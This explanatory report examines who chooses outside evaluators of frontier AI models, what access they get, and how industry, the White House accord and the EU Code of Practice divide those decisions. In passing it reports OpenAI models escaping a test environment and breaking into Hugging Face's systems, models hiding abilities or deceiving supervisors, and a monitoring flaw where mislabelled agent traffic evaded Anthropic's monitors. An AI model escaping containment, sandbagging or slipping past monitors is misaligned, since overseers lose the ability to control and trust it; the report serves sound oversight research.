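# Who should decide which outside evaluators test frontier AI models, and with what access and methods

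## What gets allocated when outsiders test an AI model

A third-party evaluation of an AI model is a test of the model, or a review of the developer's evidence about its safety, by an organisation outside the company that built it. Evaluators focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, built by companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They try to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives the people supervising it and, increasingly, whether the developer's safeguards work. Evaluators include specialist groups such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and, since September 2026, the consulting firm Accenture.

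In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, set out why developers invite outsiders to test their models. An outsider can check the developer's tests, try quite different ones, or lend expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum added that assessors should get only the "minimum information necessary".

Anyone with an account can test a model once it is on sale, but public access is poorly suited to evaluation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards on the public version can hide what the underlying model can do, and that usage limits can leave a tester with too few runs for statistically sound results. Testing at this stage also comes too late to inform the decision to release the model. Better testing requires the developer's cooperation, so someone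 has to decide which outsiders get it and how much.

### Why access is scarce

Giving outsiders deep access is risky. A helpful-only model, one with few or no safety restrictions, would assist a dishonest evaluator with a cyberattack. Some technical outputs let an outsider work out details of the model's size and architecture, which are trade secrets. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Guarding against leaks can be burdensome. In February 2026, for example, METR described six confidentiality levels for its information. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

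Outside testing is also expensive. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigate on its premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the work took six days instead of the planned two, and that the AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The developer's staff must also vet the visitors, prepare their laptops and answer their questions.

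The supply of skilled evaluators may be the hardest constraint to relax quickly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pool of qualified people that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. While one of them is working inside Anthropic, Google cannot use that person's time. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026), but training people who understand both AI testing and a field such as virology will take longer than committing the money.

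### Six decisions inside one question

Allocating outside testing involves six decisions: who is eligible to evaluate, who is chosen, how deep their access goes, which methods they use, who pays, and who sees and publishes the results. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers currently control most of these decisions. But they can be made separately, and different parties already make some of them.

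Eligibility is one of the things that get allocated. SB 813, a California law of September 2026, lets a state agency designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that show expertise, independence and documented methods for assessing AI. California therefore controls who may carry the title, but no developer has to use an IVO, and each still decides whom to hire, if anyone. Developers can also select evaluators without an official list. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio as its evaluators and gave the company's criteria, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

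Choosing a good evaluator does little to determine what that evaluator may examine. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised all four choices but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

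The evaluator usually chooses the methods, though the developer can narrow them by setting the scope of the test. Bodies that cannot select or pay evaluators can also influence the methods. For example, NAAIMES (2026), a network through which nine countries and the European Union cooperate on the science of AI testing, has issued best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators.

Evaluators are funded in different ways. METR runs on donations, although developers give it model access and free usage. Other evaluators are paid by the company they assess, which creates a conflict of interest. Control over publication also varies. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments at Anthropic, and more than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want every evaluator to keep full editorial control. Contracts can be much more restrictive.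 Charnock, Williams and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before any findings appear, so the public would learn nothing, however deep the evaluator's access had been.

In METR's work at Anthropic, then, the company picks the evaluator and grants the access, donors fund the evaluator, and METR publishes. Kalkar and colleagues would divide these powers much further. One body would decide who qualifies as an evaluator, a separately governed fund administrator would assign evaluators and pay them from compulsory company fees, and an arbitration authority would rule on disputes over access. Most of these institutions do not exist yet.

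Control over access can undo the other five decisions. Even if a regulator chooses the evaluator and a public fund pays for the work, the evaluator will find little if the developer allows only a few days of ordinary queries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats.

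### The ladder of access

With API-only access, the lowest level, the evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs through an API, an interface that lets one program query another. Most outside testing has taken this form. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, have let evaluators query checkpoints (snapshots of a model) before release. This access is enough to find obvious weaknesses. But if the model does not explain how to culture a pathogen, the evaluator cannot easily tell whether it lacks the capability or is refusing.

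A helpful-only model removes much of that doubt, because it rarely refuses. METR and SecureBio have both tested helpful-only models. Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, can also show a model holding back on purpose. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR their most capable internal models with the raw traces.

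Next come logits and activations. Logits are the scores a model assigns to every possible next token, or word fragment, before one is chosen. Converted into probabilities, they let an evaluator compute how likely a given answer is instead of waiting for it to turn up. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × …

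If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer, a tester who can only sample needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, whereas a tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate that answer's probability directly. OpenAI has in the past let outsiders view these probabilities for output tokens. Activations, the network's internal numerical states as it processes text, can help reveal that a model is hiding an ability, though the evidence for this comes from models whose weights are public. As of January 2026, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, outside evaluators had not piloted full internal access on a closed model.

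Evaluators with fine-tuning access train the model further on their own data to see whether safety training removed a dangerous skill or only hid it. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning on custom data. Giving evaluators the weights, the model's learned parameters, lets them run nearly any experiment but also makes it possible to steal the model. In practice, outsiders get the weights when a developer publishes them for everyone, and tests on these open models have exposed harmful behaviours that querying missed.

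The highest level of access covers internal documents, systems and staff. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Changing one software setting mislabelled an agent's traffic, which made the monitors much less likely to look at it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Queries to a model would not have exposed it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about the Hugging Face break-in, which happened well before the stage when outsiders usually test.

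Evaluators' access doesn't fit neatly on a single scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-box, grey-box and white-box access (queries only, some internals, all internals) as cumulative, but puts source code, training data and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box". An evaluator can have high-level access without being able to query the model. METR and Redwood, for example, spent six days in OpenAI's offices but could not query the model involved in the incident.

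### The access levels proposed in January 2026

Terms such as "appropriate access" are vague. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to define them more precisely by separately grading access to the model, information about it, and time. They then combined these grades into three levels, each including what the level below it provides.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
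| Model access | Queries to the model, its checkpoints and helpful-only versions; reasoning traces; safety filters on or off | Adds unrestricted fine-tuning, control over sampling, token probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Adds full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom training objective; direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, outline of training topics, assertions about internal tests, performance of safeguards | Adds detailed test methods and tool settings | Adds breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
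| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that hinge on the results |

The authors believe the levels match the grades of access described in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, though they concede that the Code is open to interpretation. Level 1 is more demanding than the label "black-box" suggests. It includes the first three rungs of the ladder and gives evaluators 20 business days, whereas the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week in 2025. The authors think companies can clearly provide Level 2 access today.

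They also warn against treating one kind of access as a replacement for another. A complete description of the training data will hardly help an evaluator find a hidden backdoor through queries alone, and extensive documentation is of little use to someone with four days to read it. The scheme covers tests for dangerous capabilities, so it excludes interviews with staff and work on live internal systems. It also doesn't address how evaluators should differ from one another, though evaluators who all work at Level 1 share the same limit on what they can find.

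### Generating facts and analysing evidence

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the job. In notes on third-party risk assessment posted to the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research separates fact generation from evidence analysis. Fact generation means producing new evidence, for example by measuring whether a model has a dangerous capability or hiring specialists to break into the company's network. Evidence analysis means judging what facts imply about risk. Most of these facts already exist, and many come from the company.

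The first kind of work requires access to the model or system and enough time to fix tests that fail. An analyst may never query the model, but needs unredacted reports and answers to follow-up questions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided the unredacted report and other materials. Such reviews can be harshly critical. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

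Shlegeris doubts that the same organisation should do both jobs, since the skills seem so different, and suspects that outsiders should generate only a small share of the facts that matter. The second claim is questionable. The Frontier Model Forum itself acknowledges that documents describe intended designs, which may differ from what is running. An analyst reading an accurate account of Anthropic's monitoring policy would probably have missed the faulty setting that METR found by attacking the system. It seems necessary for outsiders to generate some facts themselves, at least to spot-check the company's figures.

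Secrecy also affects the two jobs differently. Evidence analysis often ends in a conclusion that rests on facts the reader isn't allowed to see. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult. The terms of publication therefore matter a good deal, because readers need to know at least what the analyst saw and what the developer removed.

The table below shows how the six decisions are made under five arrangements. Under "regulated choice", a government sets the qualifications for evaluators, but the developer still picks the evaluator. The assignment column follows Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, and the clearinghouse column describes a proposed independent body that would match evaluators to developers, so both describe plans more than practice.

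| Decision | Developer choice | Regulated choice | Assignment | Government testing | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Developer | Regulator, by licence or legal criteria | Designation body | Government, by creating the institute | Clearinghouse or a separate accreditor |
| Who is picked | Developer | Developer, among those eligible | Fund administrator | The institute itself | Clearinghouse |
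| Depth of access | Developer | Developer, above any legal minimum | Evaluator proposes, designation body checks, arbitrator settles disputes | Developer and institute, by agreement, unless law compels access | Clearinghouse, in negotiation with the developer |
| Methods | Evaluator, within the developer's scope | Evaluator, within any official standards | Evaluator, under an approved plan | Institute | Evaluator, perhaps with coordination |
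| Who pays | Developer or donors | Usually the developer | Developers, through a compulsory pool | Taxpayers | Developers or donors, perhaps through the clearinghouse |
| Who sees and publishes | Depends on the contract | Depends on the law and the contract | Full report to company and designation body; public statement for everyone else | Institute, within its agreement or legal powers | Depends on the clearinghouse's terms |

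## The case for letting developers choose

Unless the law requires otherwise, the company that built a model decides which outsiders test it. The Frontier Model Forum's technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is the developers' own account of how the Forum's member companies use outside assessors, or have considered using them. It describes a process in which the developer decides when an outsider would help, what the outsider should do and how much access the job requires, and it gives reasons for each choice. The report barely discusses regulators or independent matching bodies, and it does not argue against them.

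### What developers want outsiders to do

The Forum divides outside assessment into three functions: confirmation (checking the developer's work), robustness (testing the same safety claims with different methods), and supplementation (lending expertise). Supplementation has little to do with checking. For example, a developer might bring in biosecurity experts to design tests for its own use.

These functions cover six kinds of work, which need quite different access.

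| Function and type of work | What the assessor does | What the assessor needs | Weakness the Forum acknowledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation: replication | Reruns the developer's tests, usually those with surprising or borderline results | A near-identical model, exact prompts and scoring rules | Expensive; developers cannot always share their techniques securely |
| Confirmation: methodology review | Judges whether the tests measure what they should | Test designs, their justification, scoring and statistical methods | Misses mistakes made while running the tests |
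| Confirmation: holistic review | Follows the reasoning from test results to the claim that the model is safe | Risk analyses, test evidence, the thresholds used for decisions | Relies on documents, which may not match the running system |
| Robustness: open-ended assessment | Tests the model with the assessor's own methods | A representative model and existing documents; perhaps a version with limited safety training | Assessors' methods vary in quality, and experts are scarce |
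| Robustness: adversarial testing | Tries to break the safeguards | A model with its safeguards on, known vulnerabilities, content rules | Even expert teams can miss an attack |
| Supplementation | Designs specialist tests for the developer | Knowledge of the system and a defined task | Depends on working smoothly with the developer's staff |

The best argument for letting someone who understands the job set the terms is probably that different assessments need different access. A methodology reviewer might ask whether a test about pathogens measures the ability to build a biological weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology, which can be answered without access to the model. An assessor looking for new ways around the safeguards needs many hours with it. A rule that gave every assessor the same access would therefore give some too little and others confidential information they didn't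 need. It does not follow that the person setting the terms must work for the developer.

The Forum's categories are also looser than they look. It allows a developer's own employees to do an open-ended assessment if they know the field and are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. Such a team may well find things its colleagues missed, but it cannot reassure an outsider who doubts the company's account, and that reassurance is one of the main reasons for having third-party evaluators.

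### Why the developer should make the match

The first reason to let developers choose is that they know their own systems well. The Forum writes that internal teams "possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes" and that outside assessments complement their work without replacing it. A developer knows which results fell close to a danger threshold, which safeguards are new, and where its own staff lack expertise. Anyone else assigning evaluators would have to get most of this information from the developer.

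The argument is close to decisive for supplementation, where the company is buying help it knows it needs, but weaker for the other two functions. A developer that has overlooked a risk will not think of hiring someone to look for it, and the Forum itself values outsiders because they can find risks "invisible to internal evaluation frameworks". The developer's knowledge is therefore a better reason to consult it about the choice of evaluator than to let it choose alone.

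The second consideration is secrecy. The Forum wants assessors to show that they can protect confidential information before they receive any, and it wants companies to shield their training data and model weights. It adds that a detailed description of the safeguards could help an attacker defeat them. These are serious risks, and a developer that had to admit any evaluator a regulator sent would reasonably want assurances. But they justify only a right to turn away evaluators with poor security, not a right to choose among evaluators that have passed the same security checks.

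Developers can also move quickly. The Forum does not make this argument outright, but it says that companies bring in assessors at the times "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and its advice shows why timing matters. A methodology review is most useful early, while the developer can still change its tests. Open-ended testing works best on a model close to the one customers will use, which may exist only shortly before release. The developer knows when each of these moments arrives. If it already has a contract with an evaluator, it can hand over a new version without waiting for an outside body to assign an evaluator. It can also extend the work at short notice, as OpenAI did during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

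If the company has fixed its launch date, an evaluator that starts late has less time to test. An outside body that assigns evaluators might delay a release, and some people would consider that an advantage if the tests were unfinished.

Letting developers choose also lets them fit the evaluator to the risk. The Forum thinks targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. A model that approaches or crosses a threshold might also need robustness testing. Qualified assessors are so few that it makes sense to use their time where the danger is greatest, and a single legal rule for all models could easily waste it.

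But the developer's own tests usually establish how close the model is to a threshold. Suppose that a company uses poor tools to test a model's skill at cyberattacks and concludes that the model is well below the threshold. Under the Forum's approach, the company may then ask an outsider for only a limited check of those results, so the error reduces the outside testing needed to catch it. A careful replication might catch the mistake, but only if the developer asked for one and the assessor did more than repeat the same tests with the same tools. Someone other than the developer could address this problem by ordering open-ended tests of some models that appear safe.

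Finally, developers may be the best judges of evaluators. The Forum notes that outsiders' methods vary in quality and that no technical standards exist for tests of dangerous capabilities, so the results are hard to compare. Without standards, choosing an evaluator depends on expert judgement, and the people best able to judge often work for the developers. People disagree about whether developers use that judgement to find the most capable evaluator or the most agreeable one.

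### How a voluntary engagement works

Voluntary engagements have no standard form, and the Forum says its members differ in their aims and methods. The main steps are still fairly predictable.

The developer decides that a model needs outside evaluation, selects one of the jobs described above and invites an evaluator it trusts. Evaluators can offer their services, but they have no right to an invitation, and without one they can do little except test the public version after release.

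The two sides then agree on a contract that defines the scope of the work, binds the evaluator to confidentiality and sets rules for handling data. It may also settle what the evaluator can publish and whether the developer can end the arrangement early. The parties accept these terms before anyone knows what the tests will find, so an evaluator that has agreed to a narrow scope will struggle to widen it after noticing something odd outside it.

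Next the developer provides access, which for remote testing may include an account, a snapshot of the model and some documents. The evaluator then tests the model or reads the evidence, and company staff answer questions. For reviews of a developer's whole safety argument, the Forum recommends repeated rounds of feedback, which let the two sides clear up complicated points and explore problems together.

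The developer has good reason to read the evaluator's draft before publication. The developer can correct factual errors and ask the evaluator to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. It can also press for gentler wording. Readers cannot tell which of these happened unless the evaluator keeps the final say and discloses what it removed at the developer's request.

The results may appear as a separate report or as a few paragraphs in the developer's system card, the document a company publishes to describe a new model and its tests. If the results stay private, the testing can still help improve the model, but it gives outsiders no evidence about the model.

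### What access developers have given

The terms of recent engagements vary widely. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run tests they have already built, but leaves little time to fix a failing test or follow up a strange result. A finding of no danger after so little time is weak evidence, because better elicitation might have produced a different result.

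METR got much deeper access in early 2026, both to study four companies' internal models and, in March, to attack Anthropic's monitoring. Developers chose METR for this work and agreed to the terms. Defenders of developer choice can fairly cite these cases as evidence that voluntary access can deepen quickly and can extend to systems a regulator might not have thought to ask about, such as a company's live monitoring.

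OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. METR and Redwood Research could use the records to study what the model had done, but they could not query the model, so they could not rerun it under different conditions to learn what had caused the behaviour or how often it would recur.

The company set the terms in each of these engagements, which otherwise have little in common. Anthropic's generous terms in March 2026 did not commit Google to anything, or even Anthropic the next time. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has limited power to demand the same terms again. The voluntary system has done well at discovering what deep access can achieve, but it has done less to make that access dependable.

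### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the US government adopted developer choice as its main response to a run of AI safety incidents. President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

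The companies promised four layers of controls, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
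3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The third layer calls only for what the Forum terms confirmation, in which the auditor checks whether the company's controls do what the company intended. A monitoring system could pass such an audit even if it was designed to detect the wrong behaviour. The layer doesn't require a company to let outsiders test the model with their own methods, though a company could choose to do so. The auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's board, so it's unclear how much of them the public will see, even though the signatories said the four layers would give the public confidence.

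The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company promised to set up its own safety team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the other commitments. Each company is to announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls, also by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by then.

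Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing the December deadline. The deadline covers only hiring an auditor, and Stan found no date by which the auditor must finish. Companies are to hire their auditors at least a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may begin without a settled standard to apply. The auditor could use the interval to advise the company on its controls, but would then be reviewing its own advice.

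The commitments don't specify who qualifies as an auditor or what access the auditor must receive. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors. A company could apparently comply by giving METR weeks inside its offices or by giving an accounting firm some policy documents. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with outside evaluators before the deadlines were set, so the December date may change very little for them.

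### The auditors' objection

Professional auditors have made some of the sharpest criticisms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. The firm's objectivity is in doubt if it helped design the controls, and customers may read the report as approval of the whole system even if the worst risks were outside the scope.

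Desai's remedies are minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before the work begins, published methods and independent review of the auditors' own work. Reports would state what the auditor examined and what was left out. Desai also wants auditors to have access to enough evidence and the freedom to report bad news, but does not specify a level of access. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules. It adds the commercial argument that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

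Both authors have a financial interest in what they recommend. Schellman provides the kind of accredited AI assurance that Desai recommends, and Sullivan audits technology companies. Rules that required accreditation would bring business to established audit firms and might exclude small research groups that are better at testing models. Desai partly anticipates this worry, conceding that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. The authors' interests are a reason to be wary of their remedies, but don't affect their complaint, which anyone can check against the four layers.

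The administration has defended the accord mainly by citing the companies' sense of responsibility. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and said they understood that they had to do it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is based on the same idea, that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely.

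The Forum's claim that developers know their systems best would be a stronger reply, but it would not answer Desai's objection either. Desai objects that a customer or regulator reading two favourable reports cannot tell which auditor was competent, independent and free to investigate. Desai does not deny that Anthropic understands Claude better than an auditor does. A developer's expertise might help it choose an excellent auditor, but outsiders would have to take the quality of that choice on trust.

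Some of the signatories seem to regard the arrangement as provisional. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", Basu reported, and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. The Forum also says that outside assessment still lacks common methods, clear guidelines on access and sustainable funding, among other things. Each developer would find it difficult to supply these on its own, whichever evaluators it chose.

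## How the EU Code of Practice divides the choice

The White House accord leaves each company to decide what makes an auditor independent and how much the auditor may see. The European Union has rules on both points in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the Code still pick their own evaluators, but they agree to pick ones who meet certain conditions, to give them enough access and time, and to explain the choice to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of these models. The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, whether or not the company has signed the Code.

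### Who has signed, and what signing means

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared it to help companies comply with the AI Act, and signing should bring less administrative work and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following the Code is following the law. This probably overstates the protection, because Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore still find that a company that followed the Code had breached the Act.

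Only the Code's Safety and Security chapter deals with outside testing. It covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The chapter's chairs assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have such models, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

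The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Most of the smaller signatories probably have no model powerful enough for that chapter to matter.

Companies that have not signed the Code must still obey Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the Code, not from Article 55, so Meta can more easily argue than Google that its own tests are enough.

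### The duty to use outsiders

The main rule, in Appendix 3.5 of the chapter, requires a Signatory to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", in addition to its own staff, test a model before release. This duty applies separately to each systemic risk. The Code specifies four that every Signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company might therefore need biosecurity specialists for one risk and hackers for another, or be exempt for one risk but not the others.

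There are two exemptions. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The new model then has to pass three tests:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
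3. No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

This exemption is sensible when evaluators are scarce. A month of bioweapons testing has little benefit if the model is a smaller, cheaper version of one that outsiders have already examined. But the company chooses the reference model and runs the benchmarks. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if no outsider has tested it. Quick benchmarks are also better at measuring skill than at revealing a tendency to deceive, and the third test covers only differences the company knows about. Samwald and colleagues do ask for a wide safety margin where information is poor.

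The other exemption applies when a Signatory looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The Signatory must have searched early, "such as through a public call open for 20 business days", and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It does not have to postpone the release, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises this exemption as applying when evaluators "cannot be secured after reasonable efforts". The Code's wording is looser, because it describes how a company must search for evaluators but not what terms it must offer them. A company could keep a call open for 20 business days while proposing a low fee and severe limits on publication, and then report that nobody suitable had accepted. The AI Office would have good grounds to object,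 since the Code requires readers to interpret every measure in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But the model would probably already be on sale by then.

To be adequately qualified, evaluators must have experience evaluating models and significant expertise in the risk. They must also have suitable information-security protocols and agree to protect any commercial secrets they will see. Appendix 3.4 gives examples of the expertise an evaluation team should have: a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, a published evaluation method that others have reviewed or widely used, or three years' work in a directly relevant field.

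Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's tests without the evaluator's express permission. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model to answer them well, which would make the next round of results nearly worthless. The rule makes security harder, because a company with no record of what someone does with a helpful-only model will struggle to notice misuse. Evaluators can waive the protection, so the two sides can negotiate a compromise, such as logs that the company opens only after a suspected breach.

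### What evaluators should receive

Appendix 3.4 describes the resources that an evaluation team needs, and Appendix 3.5 extends them to outsiders. The list is generous:

- **Model access:** this includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients (which show how small changes inside a model would alter its output), logits, chains of thought (reasoning traces) and the version with the fewest safeguards.
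- **Information:** evaluators should have the model's specifications and system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as the risk and method require.
- **Time:** they need enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. In most cases, the Code suggests, that means 20 business days or more.
- **Other resources:** these include computing power for long and repeated runs, enough staff, and engineering help to find software faults or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. A company may rely on an outside evaluator's assurance that it has enough staff.

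However, the Code requires only that all this access be "adequate", a word it does not define. It does define "appropriate", as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. An evaluator could use that definition to argue for access to activations when looking for hidden abilities. The company could reply that activations aren't necessary, because the evaluator can learn enough from the chains of thought. The access levels proposed in January 2026 are more precise, but no Signatory has to adopt them.

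Security concerns can also reduce how much access counts as adequate. A Signatory must consider the risk that deeper access poses to the model and take suitable precautions. Anyone who might be able to read or change unreleased weights needs a background check. These provisions seem to favour giving access with safeguards over refusing it, but they don't settle disagreements between the company and the evaluator.

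The 20-day figure is firmer, but the Code gives it as an example of a suitable period, not a minimum. Outside evaluators had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week, roughly a quarter of that time. A company might defend such a short period if the evaluator was only rerunning a familiar test, but it would be much harder to defend for a new test of a new danger.

### Can a paid evaluator be independent?

The qualification tests cover competence and security. The chapter's glossary covers independence, defining an "independent external" person or organisation as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" or its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the company's control, protected by contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

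An evaluator can be paid by a company without depending on it. An evaluator that earns €5 million a year could lose a €200,000 contract with Google and carry on, but it probably could not if the contract were worth €3 million a year. Under the ordinary meaning of "dependence", the evaluator would qualify with the smaller contract but not the larger one, though the Code sets no percentage of income at which dependence begins.

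An evaluator paid by the provider can meet the Code's definition, though many small evaluators with a single large client should not. Signatories are supposed to "appoint" evaluators, and the definition itself provides for a contract between them. This wording counts against a stricter reading that would treat any fee as dependence and so exclude commercial evaluators altogether.

A larger weakness of the definition is that it considers one Signatory at a time. An evaluator that earns a quarter of its income from each of four developers depends entirely on the industry, even though it may not depend on any one developer. Evaluators can also need access more than money. METR is funded by donations, but it could do little of its work on unreleased models if developers stopped inviting it. Treating that as "operational dependence" would disqualify almost everyone with relevant experience, which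 the drafters almost certainly did not intend.

The AI Office is trying to clarify the requirements and has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the resulting report. The Commission said in its invitation to the workshop that the AI Office was working with experts to develop the requirements. Separate thresholds for an evaluator's income from one developer and from all developers would remove much of the doubt about the requirements.

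### What the company still decides

The Signatory chooses the evaluator, judges whether it is qualified and independent, sets the access and decides whether an exemption applies. The Code requires the Signatory to defend these decisions in a Safety and Security Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. The report must describe the access that evaluators had, unless the Signatory arranges for them to describe it to the AI Office themselves. The Signatory must also explain its choice of evaluator "based on the qualification criteria" or, if no outside evaluator took part, justify the exemption.

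That explanation should expose a company that hired an incompetent evaluator. It does much less to expose evaluator shopping, in which a company picks the evaluator most likely to give a favourable result. If five groups are qualified, the company can choose the most lenient and truthfully report that that group meets every criterion. The Code does not require the company to name the other four or say why it did not choose them.

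The Code protects evaluators better after a model's release than before it. Under Measure 3.5 of the chapter, a Signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version, any available chains of thought and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The Signatory must publish its criteria for assessing applications. It may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Appendix 3.5 has no equivalent rules, so evaluators who test before release, and have the best chance of influencing the launch, must rely on their contracts for protection.

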